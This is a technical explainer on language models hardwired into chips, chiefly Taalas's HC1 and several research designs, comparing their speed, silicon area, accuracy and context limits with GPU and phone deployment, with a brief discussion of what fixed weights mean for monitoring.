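# Language Models Built into Processor Hardware: Trade-offs Against Cloud Deployment and Consequences for Monitoring

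## What it means to build a language model into a processor

A large language model is a computer system that reads text and writes a continuation of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use one to produce their replies. Models differ mainly in their weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine the model's output. The weights are normally stored in a file. A computer loads the file into memory and a general-purpose chip does the arithmetic, so the operator can switch models by loading a different file.

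A hardwired model has its weights built into the chip's circuitry at the factory, and nobody can change them afterwards. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dates the idea of hardwired neural networks to the 1980s. But the first chip to contain a modern language model in this form, the HC1 from the Canadian company Taalas, appeared only in February 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with eight billion weights that Meta released in July 2024.

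### How a model reads and writes

A model handles text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. To produce one token, the chip turns the text so far into lists of numbers and combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, which computes a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software picks one of the high-scoring tokens and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next token.

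Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that running a language model has two phases with very different demands. During prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt at once. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. The key-value (KV) cache connects the phases. It is rewritable working memory that stores the conversation so far as intermediate results, which the chip uses to process later tokens. Without it, the chip would have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

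Decode is slow on a normal chip because of where the weights are. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the weights of Llama 3 8B at 16 gigabytes when each weight takes 16 bits. That is far more than the fast memory on an ordinary processor can hold, so the weights stay in separate memory chips. The processor fetches a piece, uses it, and overwrites it with the next piece. By the time it has finished one token it has gone through the whole file, and the next token needs all of it again, including the early pieces that are no longer there. So the processor goes back to the beginning and reads the weights from memory a second time, then a third, for as long as the answer lasts. (Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, which shortens the read without removing it.)

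A standard formula, the roofline model, gives the ceiling that this puts on a chip:

$$\text{attainable rate} = \min(P_{\text{peak}},\ B \cdot I)$$

Here $P_{\text{peak}}$ is the chip's maximum arithmetic rate, $B$ is the rate at which memory delivers bytes, and $I$ is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it receives. In decode for a single user, each 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so $I$ is about 1. In prefill with a 1,000-token prompt, the chip loads each weight once and uses it for all 1,000 tokens, so $I$ rises to about 1,000. Prefill therefore keeps the arithmetic units busy, while decode leaves most of them idle as they wait for data from memory.

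Operators reduce the problem by batching, or writing answers for many users together so that one reading of the weights yields a token for each of them. Batching does little to reduce reads of the KV cache, because every conversation has its own. Patel and Singh calculate that a single cache for Llama 3 8B grows from about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens to 17 gigabytes at 128,000, which is more than the weights themselves. Another common remedy is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the 16 gigabytes of weights shrink to 4, so the chip has a quarter as much weight data to read. The model loses some accuracy, because each stored weight is a coarser approximation of the one that training produced.

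### Four ways to put a model on a chip

Data-centre operators usually load a model's weights into programmable chips, typically graphics processing units (GPUs) or the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs. This is the most flexible arrangement, because an operator can change the model by transferring a file. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a hardwired design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*. They object that programmable chips treat the weights as constantly changing data, even though a company that serves models typically deploys only one or a few.

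Groq and Cerebras, which make specialised chips, shorten the distance the weights travel by loading them into fast memory on the processor. The newsletter article *Hardwired* reports that Cerebras builds a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer to make room for 44 gigabytes of this memory. Models outgrew this memory too, and Ma and Patterson report that both companies later had to add external memory. In both kinds of memory, the weights remain a file that the operator can replace.

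Phones and laptops can also load a model into a neural processing unit (NPU), a block of circuitry for AI arithmetic that sits beside the main processor. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* names versions of Qualcomm's Snapdragon and AMD's Ryzen among the chips that contain one. Room for the model is limited. Ma and Patterson note that the stacked high-bandwidth memory of data-centre chips is infeasible in a mobile device, and that such devices run models with far fewer weights, shorter conversations and smaller number formats. A mobile device also has a single user, so it cannot share each reading of the weights across many users.

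Llama 3 8B in its 16-bit form would completely fill a 16-gigabyte device, so quantization is almost necessary. The owner can still change the model. In November 2026 the chipmaker SiMa.ai announced a software update for its Modalix chip, a processor for drones and robots. CiOL's *SiMa.ai Launches Palette 3.0 to Run More AI Models on One Chip* (2026) reports that the updated chip can run several models side by side and supports OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

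A more rigid kind of chip has one family of models built into its structure but leaves the weights replaceable. This was the original idea of Etched, a San Jose startup. Nearly all large language models share an architecture, the transformer, whose layers repeat the same pattern of matrix multiplications. Hardwareluxx's *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip* describes how Etched's first design, Sohu, fixes that pattern and the data movement it requires in silicon. A compiler then maps each transformer onto the fixed units. A customer could swap one transformer for another but could not expect to run a model with a different architecture.

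The hardware Etched now sells seems less strictly limited to one architecture than Sohu as first conceived. In its launch announcement, Etched (2026) lists Mamba among the models its systems run, along with DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. Unlike a transformer, which looks back over every earlier token, Mamba carries a running summary of the text.

The most rigid design is the hardwired model, in which the chip has no weights to fetch. The HC1 keeps them in mask ROM, read-only memory whose contents are set by the pattern the factory prints on the chip. Its maker is Taalas, which AMD has since bought, as DQ Channels reports in *AMD acquires Taalas to sharpen its AI inference edge*. According to heise online, the chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B. The weights are heavily quantized, in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, concedes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that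 this loses some quality compared with the same model on a GPU. A GPU operator could quickly load a more precise version of the weights, but the quantization on a hardwired chip is permanent.

Even the HC1 has rewritable memory next to its mask ROM, because the KV cache changes with every token. Wright and colleagues point out that hardwiring does not reduce the traffic to and from this cache, so it removes only part of the memory problem.

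The same rewritable memory can hold an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a fixed model's behaviour. With the usual kind, a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a layer with a table of weights $W$ and input $x$ computes $Wx + B(Ax)$ instead of $Wx$, where $A$ and $B$ are two thin tables of new numbers. The added term corrects the layer's output while $W$ stays unchanged. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin tables are 16 numbers wide, $A$ and $B$ together contain less than one per cent as many numbers as $W$. An adapter can give the model a new tone or a speciality, but it can't turn Llama 3.1 8B into a different and much more capable model.

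### Who holds the chip

A chip's rigidity is independent of who holds it. A chip is operator-held if a company runs it and serves the model to others over a network, and user-held if the person or organisation using the model has physical possession of the chip. Moving a model from a data-centre GPU to a laptop changes who holds the chip but leaves the weights about as replaceable as before. Moving it from a GPU to an HC1 in the same building makes the weights harder to replace but doesn't change who holds the chip.

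A model built into a chip can run in a data centre and be offered as a cloud service, as the HC1 is. The HC1 comes as a server card, and *Hardwired* describes ten of them in one standard machine. According to heise online, Taalas aims the product at data centres rather than devices that run without a connection. When Taalas announced the chip, it offered the hardwired Llama through a public chatbot and a programming interface like the paid ones other model companies provide. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, pointed readers to the website, where they could use the model like any other cloud service and distinguish it only by its speed.

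Hardwired models in users' hands are so far a proposal. The essay *AI baked into silicon* imagines a hearing aid that interprets sound and a blood-pressure monitor that discusses the reading with its owner. Wright and colleagues expect fixed hardware to go both into data centres and into devices that today have too little power for a large model. The two questions together give four cases:

| | Operator-held chip | User-held chip |
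|---|---|---|
| **Weights can change** | GPUs and TPUs in data centres; Etched's rack systems | Neural processors in phones and laptops; SiMa.ai's Modalix in drones and robots |
| **Weights cannot change** | Taalas's HC1 behind its public chatbot; the cloud design of Liu and colleagues (proposed) | Hearing aids, wearables and medical monitors with a built-in model (proposed) |

A sale can move a chip from the left column to the right, but nothing that happens after manufacture can move one from the bottom row to the top. For example, a hospital that bought hardwired cards for its own server room would hold a fixed model, just as the owner of a hearing aid would, without any change to the cards.

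### Why accept a fixed model, and what it does to monitoring

The attraction is speed and low cost. Taalas claims that the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, while *AI baked into silicon* estimates that a fast human reader takes in about five a second. Building a single model into a chip is plausible because language models are general. When every task needed its own neural network, a chip with one network in it would have been nearly useless. Now a single model can translate, summarise or write code according to the prompt, and both Wright and colleagues and Liu and colleagues base their case on this generality.

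The weakness of this approach is that the model becomes outdated. Wright and colleagues suppose that manufacturers could release new hardware about once a year, in step with new models. *AI baked into silicon*, however, puts the interval between frontier models at around six months and concludes that hardwired chips are better suited to consumer products than to frontier models. Llama 3.1 was already 19 months old when the HC1 appeared. The analysts in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* see a market mainly in steady, high-volume work such as customer service and fraud detection, where last year's model is good enough. One of them, Manoj Chandra Jha, warns that a buyer should treat chip and model as a single short-lived asset, because both lose their value when the model falls behind.

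Monitoring depends both on who holds the chip and on whether its weights can change. *AI baked into silicon* likens a hardwired chip to an open-weight model, a model whose weights anyone can download, copy and alter, because both lack central oversight, logs of use, a means of revoking access, and updates from the manufacturer if the model turns out to have a dangerous flaw. The first three result from the user's possession of the chip, and they apply equally to a laptop that runs a downloaded model. Fixed weights make the lack of updates stricter, because even a user who wants a corrected model cannot install one. Taalas's own chatbot also has fixed weights, but every prompt reaches a server the company controls, where Taalas could record it, refuse it or switch the service off. Fixed weights have one safety advantage, which is that users cannot retrain them to remove the model's refusals,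 as people do with open-weight models, although users could attempt this in a more limited way through the adapter memory.

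## How a model's weights are fixed in silicon

### Building weights into the wiring

A factory makes a chip by printing patterns on a disc of silicon, one layer at a time. It shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, so every new pattern needs a new mask. The lowest layers form the transistors, the switches that hold data and do arithmetic. The layers above are metal wiring that connects the transistors, so two chips with identical transistors can do quite different things if their wiring differs.

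Mask ROM depends on this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ROMA*, describe the usual arrangement as a grid with a transistor at each crossing of an address line and an output line. If the factory connects the transistor, the chip reads a 1 at that crossing, and if the factory leaves the connection out, the chip reads a 0. One transistor is therefore enough for each bit. Static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast rewritable memory on a processor, needs six. In the 7-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the HC1, a ROM cell takes about a third of the area of an SRAM cell. (The nanometre figure names a generation of manufacturing. Smaller numbers mean denser chips.)

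The manufacturer of a hardwired model first designs a common base with all the transistors and most of the wiring. It then puts the weights into a few metal layers, and redraws only those layers for another model. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, Taalas changes two metal layers for each model. *How Taalas "prints" LLM onto a chip?* (2026), a blog post by a self-described hobbyist, places these two layers at the top of the stack.

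Liu and colleagues explain that the upper wiring is a good place for weights because it is coarser and cheaper to print than the lowest layers. Those layers have the finest patterns, and in a modern process some of them require extreme ultraviolet light, whose masks cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones. The team's design puts the weights in metal layers 8 to 11, so all its chips can share about 60 of some 70 masks. A factory could also make wafers up to layer 7 in advance and add the weights when it knows which model the customer wants. Chipmakers did something similar in the 1990s with prefabricated wafers of logic gates.

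The chip stores the KV cache and adapters in SRAM, which is rewritable. It also needs some ordinary multipliers for attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with earlier ones. Both numbers being multiplied in this step depend on the conversation, so the factory cannot build either into the wiring.

To process a token, the chip sends a list of numbers through the fixed circuits of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers in order. At each layer it also adds an entry to the KV cache and reads the earlier entries. *TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a GPU operator can merge an adapter into the weights beforehand, but a hardwired chip has to compute the adapter's correction separately for every token.

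### Inside the HC1

TSMC makes the HC1 in its 6-nanometre process. The chip measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and has 53 billion transistors. Dividing both figures by the model's eight billion weights gives the density:

$$\frac{53 \times 10^9}{8 \times 10^9} \approx 6.6 \text{ transistors per weight}, \qquad \frac{815\ \text{mm}^2}{8 \times 10^9} \approx 10^{-7}\ \text{mm}^2 \text{ per weight}$$

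The area is about a tenth of a square micrometre. Both figures count everything on the chip, including the SRAM and the control circuits.

The HC1 has too few transistors to contain a separate conventional multiplier for each weight. Liu and colleagues estimate that a circuit that multiplies by one fixed 4-bit number and adds the product to a running total needs more than 200 transistors. The multiplication alone takes 42.5 on average, so eight billion such multipliers would need 340 billion transistors, more than six times as many as the HC1 has.

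Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores four bits and also does the multiplication. He called the circuit fully digital and a clever trick that the company does not want to publicize. The four-bit figure does not quite match the chip's 3-bit and 6-bit weights. A 3-bit weight would fit in a 4-bit cell, but a 6-bit weight would need two cells or some other arrangement.

The Next Platform counted 14 patent filings under Bajic's name. One reading of Taalas's patents would explain the claim, but it is an inference that Taalas has not confirmed. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. When an input $x$ arrives, a small shared circuit could compute all 16 possible products,

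$$x w_0,\ x w_1,\ \dots,\ x w_{15},$$

and put them on wires that run past every weight that needs $x$. Each weight would then be one transistor, which the upper metal connects to one of the 16 products. When the transistor switches on, it passes that product to an adder. A choice among 16 possibilities amounts to four bits of information, so the transistor would hold the weight and deliver the product, although the multiplication itself took place elsewhere.

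In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each input is multiplied by 4,096 weights. A chip that multiplied separately for each weight would do 16.8 million multiplications, while the shared circuits would do 16 per input, or about 65,000 in total. Under this reading, the chip still has to add up the products, and it is unclear how Taalas makes the adders small enough. If each weight uses one transistor, an average of 5.6 transistors per weight remain for the adders, the SRAM and everything else.

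### Four research designs

Several research groups have published designs in enough detail to show how such sharing can work. Liu and colleagues' HNLPU holds gpt-oss 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 120 billion 4-bit weights. It reverses the order of the arithmetic. Each output of a layer is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, and because only 16 weight values $v$ exist, the chip can add first and multiply afterwards:

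$$\sum_i w_i x_i \;=\; \sum_{v} v \left( \sum_{i:\, w_i = v} x_i \right)$$

For each output, the circuit has 16 regions, one for each possible weight value $v$. Metal wires carry each of the 2,880 inputs to the region for its weight, so the weight is stored only in the wire's route. The inputs arrive one bit at a time, so each region only has to count the ones and multiply the count by $v$. A small adder then combines the 16 results. The circuit therefore needs 16 multipliers per output instead of the 2,880 a conventional one would need.

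Liu and colleagues tested the method by laying out several circuits for the same table of 1,024 by 128 weights. The most obvious design, with a fixed multiplier for each weight, took up 14.3 times as much area as the SRAM (ordinary rewritable memory) needed to store the table. Their design, which encodes the weights in the metal wiring, took up 0.95 times as much area as the SRAM. Moving the weights into the wires therefore made the circuit about 15 times denser. Together with the shared masks, this reduces the estimated mask cost 112-fold.

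The full HNLPU has 16 chips with a combined area of 13,232 square millimetres at 5 nanometres, or about 0.11 square micrometres per weight. That is close to the HC1's figure, which makes Taalas's density easier to believe, although the two designs use different manufacturing processes. HNLPU has never been manufactured, but Liu and colleagues completed the layout of its main circuits, checked it against the factory's design rules and simulated the system. The embedding tables, which convert each token into its first list of numbers, are in external memory instead of being hardwired, so they could in principle be replaced.

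Wang and colleagues designed ROMA for devices such as phones, cars and robots. It can hold Llama 3.2 3B with 4-bit weights or Llama 3 8B with 2-bit weights. The design groups the rows of its ROM in fours. Four stored bits can form only 16 patterns, so a small circuit generates the output for each pattern and the wiring selects the correct one. Taalas's patents have been read as describing a similar design, but ROMA's 16 patterns are memory contents, and a separate circuit does the multiplication.

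ROMA's ROM needs about a quarter as many transistors as a standard ROM, but more wiring. Arithmetic circuits use many transistors and little wiring, so Wang and colleagues place the ROM and the arithmetic circuits in the same area, one largely above the other. They estimate that the chip would occupy 503.7 square millimetres in a 7-nanometre process and run at more than 20,000 tokens a second. Nobody has fabricated the chip, and these figures come from synthesis, in which software translates a design into logic gates and estimates its size and power.

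Guan and colleagues consider ROMA far too large for a phone, noting that Apple's A17 Pro phone processor occupies only 103 square millimetres. Their design, TOM, would take 56.9. It holds BitNet 2B, a model with two billion ternary weights, each −1, 0 or +1. About 40 per cent of the weights are zero. TOM turns the table of weights into ordinary logic gates, and the design software creates no gates for the zero bits. The chip also cuts power to layers it isn't using, which lowers its consumption from 25.8 watts to 5.3.

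In simulation, TOM generates 3,306 tokens a second. Guan and colleagues also produced a physical layout of the ROM blocks, which fill most of the chip, and found that area and power differed from the synthesis estimates by about 5 per cent. Because TOM's weights determine which gates the chip contains, a new model would probably change the transistor layers as well as the wiring, so the manufacturer could not reuse the same transistor layers for different models.

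*BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) fits two ternary weights into one transistor. The transistor has a terminal on each side, and next to each terminal run three lines that represent −1, 0 and +1. The factory sets each weight by connecting its terminal to one of the three lines on that side. To read either weight, the chip drives the lines on that weight's side and senses the result on the other side. The circuit then adds the input, subtracts it or skips it, so it doesn't need to multiply.

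Zhang and colleagues drew a complete layout of BitROM's memory block in an old 65-nanometre process and simulated it, but they did not report a manufactured chip. They also tested how far adapters can change a ternary model, Falcon3 7B. Adapters with 0.22 per cent as many weights as the model raised its share of exactly correct answers in SQuAD, a reading test, from 3.8 to 12.1 per cent. Putting adapters on every part of each layer raised it only to 13.6 per cent.

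| Design | Model | How the chip holds the weights | Area and process | Area per weight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B, 3-bit and 6-bit | Mask ROM, with two metal layers specific to the model | 815 mm², 6 nm | 0.10 µm² | Manufactured and running |
| HNLPU | gpt-oss 120B, 4-bit | Routes of wires in metal layers 8 to 11 | 13,232 mm² over 16 chips, 5 nm | 0.11 µm² | Layout and simulation |
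| ROMA | Llama 3 8B, 2-bit | Wiring that selects one of 16 patterns | 503.7 mm², 7 nm | 0.06 µm² | Synthesis |
| TOM | BitNet 2B, ternary | Logic gates | 56.9 mm², 7 nm | 0.03 µm² | Synthesis, partial layout and simulation |
| BitROM | Falcon3 1B, ternary | Two weights per transistor | 1,671 mm² for weights and arithmetic, estimated for 14 nm | 1.7 µm² | 65 nm layout and simulation |

The areas per weight were calculated by dividing area by the number of weights. TOM's area per weight is smaller than the HC1's partly because its ternary weights each hold less information than the HC1's 4-bit weights.

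### A thousand square centimetres or eight

A compute-in-ROM chip does its arithmetic inside or right beside its read-only memory. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a conventional chip of this kind would need more than 1,000 square centimetres of silicon at 14 nanometres for LLaMA 7B. The HC1 fits a slightly larger model on about 8 square centimetres, which is roughly 1/140 as much silicon per weight.

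Zhang and colleagues give the adders as the main reason. In earlier digital designs, each small group of memory cells has its own adder tree, a branching circuit that sums many numbers at once. These designs were made for small image-recognition networks, where the extra area hardly mattered. With billions of weights, the adder trees need far more area than a chip has. BitROM shares one tree across a block of two million transistors, so the arithmetic and supporting circuits occupy only 4.8 per cent of the block. Processing takes longer, however, because small accumulators handle the weights one after another.

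The newer process also helps the HC1. Guan and colleagues measured a 3.3-fold increase in the density of standard ROM between 28 and 7 nanometres, and the step from 14 to 6 probably increases density by no more than that. If Taalas is right that it stores four bits in a transistor, that would give another factor of four over designs that store one. The remaining factor of about ten would come from arithmetic circuitry that takes up less area. Zhang and colleagues also report a density gain of about ten times for BitROM over earlier digital designs.

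This breakdown is rough because the estimate of 1,000 square centimetres is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues put LLaMA 7B at 273 times the area of ResNet-56, an image-recognition network that fits on 12 square millimetres at 65 nanometres, which works out to 33 square centimetres. Their figures for BitROM are also inconsistent. At the density they report for 65 nanometres, a billion ternary weights would take about 3 square centimetres, yet they give 16.71 square centimetres for a one-billion-weight model in the much denser 14-nanometre process. The explanation about adders is convincing, but the estimate is not evidence that a 7-billion-weight model needs nearly that much silicon.

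### Accuracy

All these designs depend on storing each weight in very few bits. Patel and Singh report that good quantization methods can reduce weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. Several of these methods give special treatment to the small share of values that matter most. The HC1's mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers may follow the same principle, though Taalas has not published the details. heise online notes that it is still unclear how the loss of quality affects complex tasks, as opposed to simple chat.

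Developers can avoid some of the loss by training a model with coarse weights from the start. Guan and colleagues report that BitNet 2B matches 16-bit models of its size on standard tests. Zhang and colleagues found that their ternary models predicted text less accurately than full-precision versions but did better on the tasks after adaptation. They tentatively attribute the better task results to less overfitting.

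Taalas planned to use standard 4-bit floating-point numbers in its second generation of chips. The standard format could matter more than the extra precision, because some developers already release models in 4-bit form. Liu and colleagues note that gpt-oss is one such model. If a chip stores exactly the numbers the developer released, hardwiring the weights doesn't reduce accuracy any further.

### Conversation length

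A chip without external memory can keep only as much of a conversation as fits in its SRAM. The HC1's transistor count gives a rough upper limit. If each weight takes one transistor, 45 billion transistors are left. If all of these were used for SRAM, at six transistors per bit, they would store about 0.94 gigabytes. Patel and Singh's figures for Llama 3 8B imply 131 kilobytes of 16-bit KV cache per token, so the limit would be about 7,000 tokens for a single conversation. Because the chip also needs transistors for adders, the real limit must be lower unless Taalas stores the cache in fewer than 16 bits per value. heise online reports that the user can configure the context length, but the memory still limits it.

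The research designs have the same problem. TOM holds 1,024 tokens, and its SRAM takes up about 14 square millimetres, or 24 per cent of the chip. Guan and colleagues find that this area grows in proportion to the context. At 4,096 tokens it would be 55 square millimetres, almost the size of the whole current chip. Wang and colleagues claim that ROMA can hold a context of up to 4,000 tokens with 288 megabytes of SRAM, which also has to hold the adapters. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that the cache uses 16-bit numbers, because a 16-bit cache for Llama 3 8B takes about half a gigabyte at that length.

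Adding external memory solves the problem but brings back some of the traffic that hardwiring was supposed to remove. Each HNLPU chip has 320 megabytes of SRAM and moves the cache into high-bandwidth memory when the SRAM is full. BitROM keeps only the earliest tokens on the chip, because the model reads them again at every later step. In a 128-token sequence, keeping the first 32 on the chip removes 43.6 per cent of reads from external memory. But Zhang and colleagues considered only sequences of 32 to 256 tokens, which is enough for a spoken command or a short question but not for a long document.

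### Large models

The HC1 is close to the largest chip that a single lithographic exposure can print, so a larger model needs denser circuits or more chips. Paresh Kharya, Taalas's head of products, told The Next Platform that the next generation would hold 20 billion weights per chip. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would need 50 chips and one with two trillion would need 100, which is more than the few tens of chips Kharya mentioned for "trillions of parameters".

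Taalas planned to connect the cards through PCI Express, the standard link for expansion cards in a computer. Each chip would hold several consecutive layers and pass its result to the next chip, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. The result is a short list of numbers, so an ordinary link can carry it. HNLPU instead divides each layer among several chips, which have to exchange partial sums within every layer and therefore need much faster connections.

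When a model is split across several hardwired chips, each chip holds different weights, so a 50-chip model would need 50 versions of the customised metal layers. Repairs would also be less convenient than in a GPU cluster, where any working GPU can load the weights of a broken one. The operator would need a spare chip hardwired with the same part of the model as the broken one.

Hardwired chips use their circuits inefficiently when they run mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many groups of weights, called experts, and the model selects a few for each token. HNLPU gives each expert its own arithmetic circuits. Because gpt-oss 120B uses four of 128 experts, about 97 per cent of a layer's expert circuits are idle while a token passes through it. A conventional system must also keep all the experts in memory, as Patel and Singh observe, but in a GPU the unused experts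 take up only memory, because the same arithmetic units serve whichever experts the model selects.

Serving many users at once puts only some of this idle hardware to use. HNLPU divides the work in each of the model's 36 layers into six stages and can process a different conversation in each stage, so it can keep all the layers busy with up to 216 conversations. But each stage handles one token at a time, so most of the experts remain idle however many users there are. This mainly wastes silicon rather than electricity. The hardwired circuits take up 69 per cent of an HNLPU chip but use only 25 per cent of its power, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the idle experts.

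### What became of the promised chips

When Taalas announced the HC1 in February 2026, it promised two successors within the year. According to heise online, a medium-sized reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering, would use the same HC1 platform, reach the company's laboratory in spring and become available as a service shortly afterwards. The Next Platform described the next product as a 20-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, due by summer, although Meta never released Llama 3.1 in that size.

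The second successor was HC2, a new generation with denser, faster circuits. Financial Express's *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* reported that HC2 would spread a frontier-scale model over several chips by winter 2026. The Next Platform named Llama and DeepSeek as candidate models and guessed that DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, would need about 35 cards.

AMD's purchase of the company then changed the plan. In August, Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities* reported that AMD would add the technology to its accelerator roadmap and develop systems combining it with Instinct GPUs. AMD had completed the purchase by 19 November, according to the Russian-language article *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). The specialised chips are meant to run particular models alongside the GPUs, but AMD has not disclosed which products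 will use them or when they will go on sale. The article names only one Taalas chip, the HC1.

Neither the medium-sized model nor HC2 seems to have reached customers by December 2026. The HC1 shows that a factory can build an eight-billion-weight model into a single chip. Taalas has so far only announced its figure of 20 billion weights per chip and its plan to run a frontier model across dozens of chips.

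## Speed and delay compared with the cloud

### Where the waiting time goes

Taalas sells the HC1 on speed, but the chip accounts for only part of the time a user waits. For an answer of $N$ tokens, the wait is

$$T = T_{\text{network}} + T_{\text{queue}} + T_{\text{prefill}} + \frac{N}{r}$$

where $r$ is the decode rate in tokens per second.

The network term is the time the prompt takes to reach the data centre plus the time the reply takes to come back. On a good connection it is usually tens of milliseconds. The queue term is the time the request waits for a free chip. Both arise because the user shares a distant machine with other people, so a user-held chip removes both, whether its model is hardwired or loaded. A hardwired chip in a data centre doesn't shorten the network trip.

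Prefill time depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. A model with eight billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token, so a 1,000-token prompt takes 16 trillion. The H200, the Nvidia data-centre GPU in Taalas's comparisons, can do roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and would need at least 16 milliseconds. The neural processors in small devices do 10 to 90 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to heise online, and would need about 0.2 to 1.6 seconds for the same prompt. A phone that saves 50 milliseconds on the network can therefore lose several times as much before producing its first word.

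Taalas's announcement gives no separate prefill time for the HC1. If the chip processed the prompt no faster than it generates output, 1,000 tokens would take about 59 milliseconds, longer than the H200's best case. Prefill could probably be faster, because all the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the second token could enter the model's first layer while the first token is in the second layer. With 32 layers busy at once, prefill would take about 2 milliseconds, but it is unknown whether the HC1 works this way.

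### The limit on decode

Decode is where hardwiring makes the largest difference, because a conventional chip has to fetch the weights again for every token. If the memory delivers $B$ bytes a second and the weights occupy $W$ bytes, then for a single user

$$r \le \frac{B}{W}$$

The H200's memory delivers 4.8 terabytes a second. An eight-billion-weight model occupies 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so the limit is 300 tokens a second. The limit rises to 600 at 8 bits and 1,200 at 4 bits.

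Finn points out in *How fast can an LLM go?* that the chip also has to read the KV cache at each step, so the full limit is $B/(W+K)$, where $K$ is the size of the cache. This hardly matters in a short conversation. With Patel and Singh's cache sizes for Llama 3 8B, the H200's 16-bit limit falls from 300 tokens a second to 290 at 4,000 tokens of conversation, and to about 145 at 128,000.

A current flagship phone has far slower memory, at about 85 gigabytes a second. With 4-bit weights, an eight-billion-weight model occupies 4 gigabytes and can run at no more than 21 tokens a second. The real rate will be lower, because the rest of the phone uses the same memory. A smaller model with three billion 4-bit weights could reach 57 tokens a second, and a two-billion-weight ternary model, packed into about 0.4 gigabytes, could reach roughly 210. TOM, the phone-sized hardwired design, runs a ternary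 model of that size at 3,306 tokens a second in simulation.

A hardwired chip doesn't fetch weights from memory, so $W$ drops out of the formula. To match the HC1's 17,000 tokens a second, a conventional chip fetching 4-bit weights would need a memory bandwidth of 68 terabytes a second, about 14 times the H200's. The HC1 still takes time to read its KV cache, add up the products and pass the results from layer to layer. At 17,000 tokens a second, each token takes 59 microseconds, or just under 2 microseconds per layer.

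Cerebras's chip shows that these remaining delays matter. *Cerebras* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) puts the bandwidth of its on-chip memory at 21 petabytes a second. The weights of an eight-billion-weight model take up 16 gigabytes, so this bandwidth would allow up to 1.3 million tokens a second. The chip's measured rate is about 2,000, so memory bandwidth is clearly not the limit. The likely causes are the small fixed delays of starting each operation, moving intermediate results and waiting for other parts of the chip to finish. On a GPU, the much longer wait for weights hides these delays.

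The following estimates apply the four terms to a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer from an eight-billion-weight model. They assume an empty queue and a 50-millisecond network round trip. The H200 decodes at 230 tokens a second, the figure in Taalas's comparison, and the phone decodes at its theoretical limit with 4-bit weights.

| Arrangement | Network | Prefill | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
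| H200 in the cloud | 0.05 s | 0.02 s | 2.2 s | 2.2 s |
| HC1 in the cloud | 0.05 s | up to 0.06 s | 0.03 s | up to 0.14 s |
| Loaded model on a phone | none | 0.2 to 1.6 s | 24 s | 24 to 25 s |
| User-held chip as fast as the HC1 (hypothetical) | none | up to 0.06 s | 0.03 s | up to 0.09 s |

Replacing the H200 with the HC1 saves about two seconds, and moving the HC1 from the data centre to the user's desk would save another 50 milliseconds. With the HC1 in the data centre, the network already takes longer than decode, so an even faster chip would make little difference to a cloud user.

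### Who measured the HC1

Bajic claims 17,000 tokens a second per user, and ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* gives the exact value as 16,960. Taalas measured this itself, with 1,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. For comparison, it took the rates for Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial AI services. The H200's rate of about 230 was Nvidia's own baseline, according to heise online, and Taalas tested Nvidia's newer B200 itself. ITdaily puts the B200 at 594 tokens a second, but it may have misread the chart, because others report about 600 for Groq.

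Outsiders have tried the public chatbot and seen slightly lower speeds. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 tokens/s for typical questions and almost 20,000 for "what is 2+2?". heise online also reached almost 16,000. CNX Software took its readings from the chatbot's own display, so they are not fully independent. But the answers arrive almost at once. When the CNX Software reviewer asked for a 100-page book about the meaning of life, the model instead wrote a 14-chapter outline in 0.064 seconds. Willison decided not to film the demo because the video would have looked like a screenshot.

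SiliconANGLE's *Taalas raises $169M in funding to develop model-specific AI chips* (2026) repeats the company's claim that the HC1 is 73 times as fast as an H200. A good part of that lead may come from storing the weights in so few bits rather than from hardwiring. An H200 with 4-bit weights could in theory reach 1,200 tokens a second, which would reduce the ratio to about 14, though the HC1 would still be well ahead for a single user.

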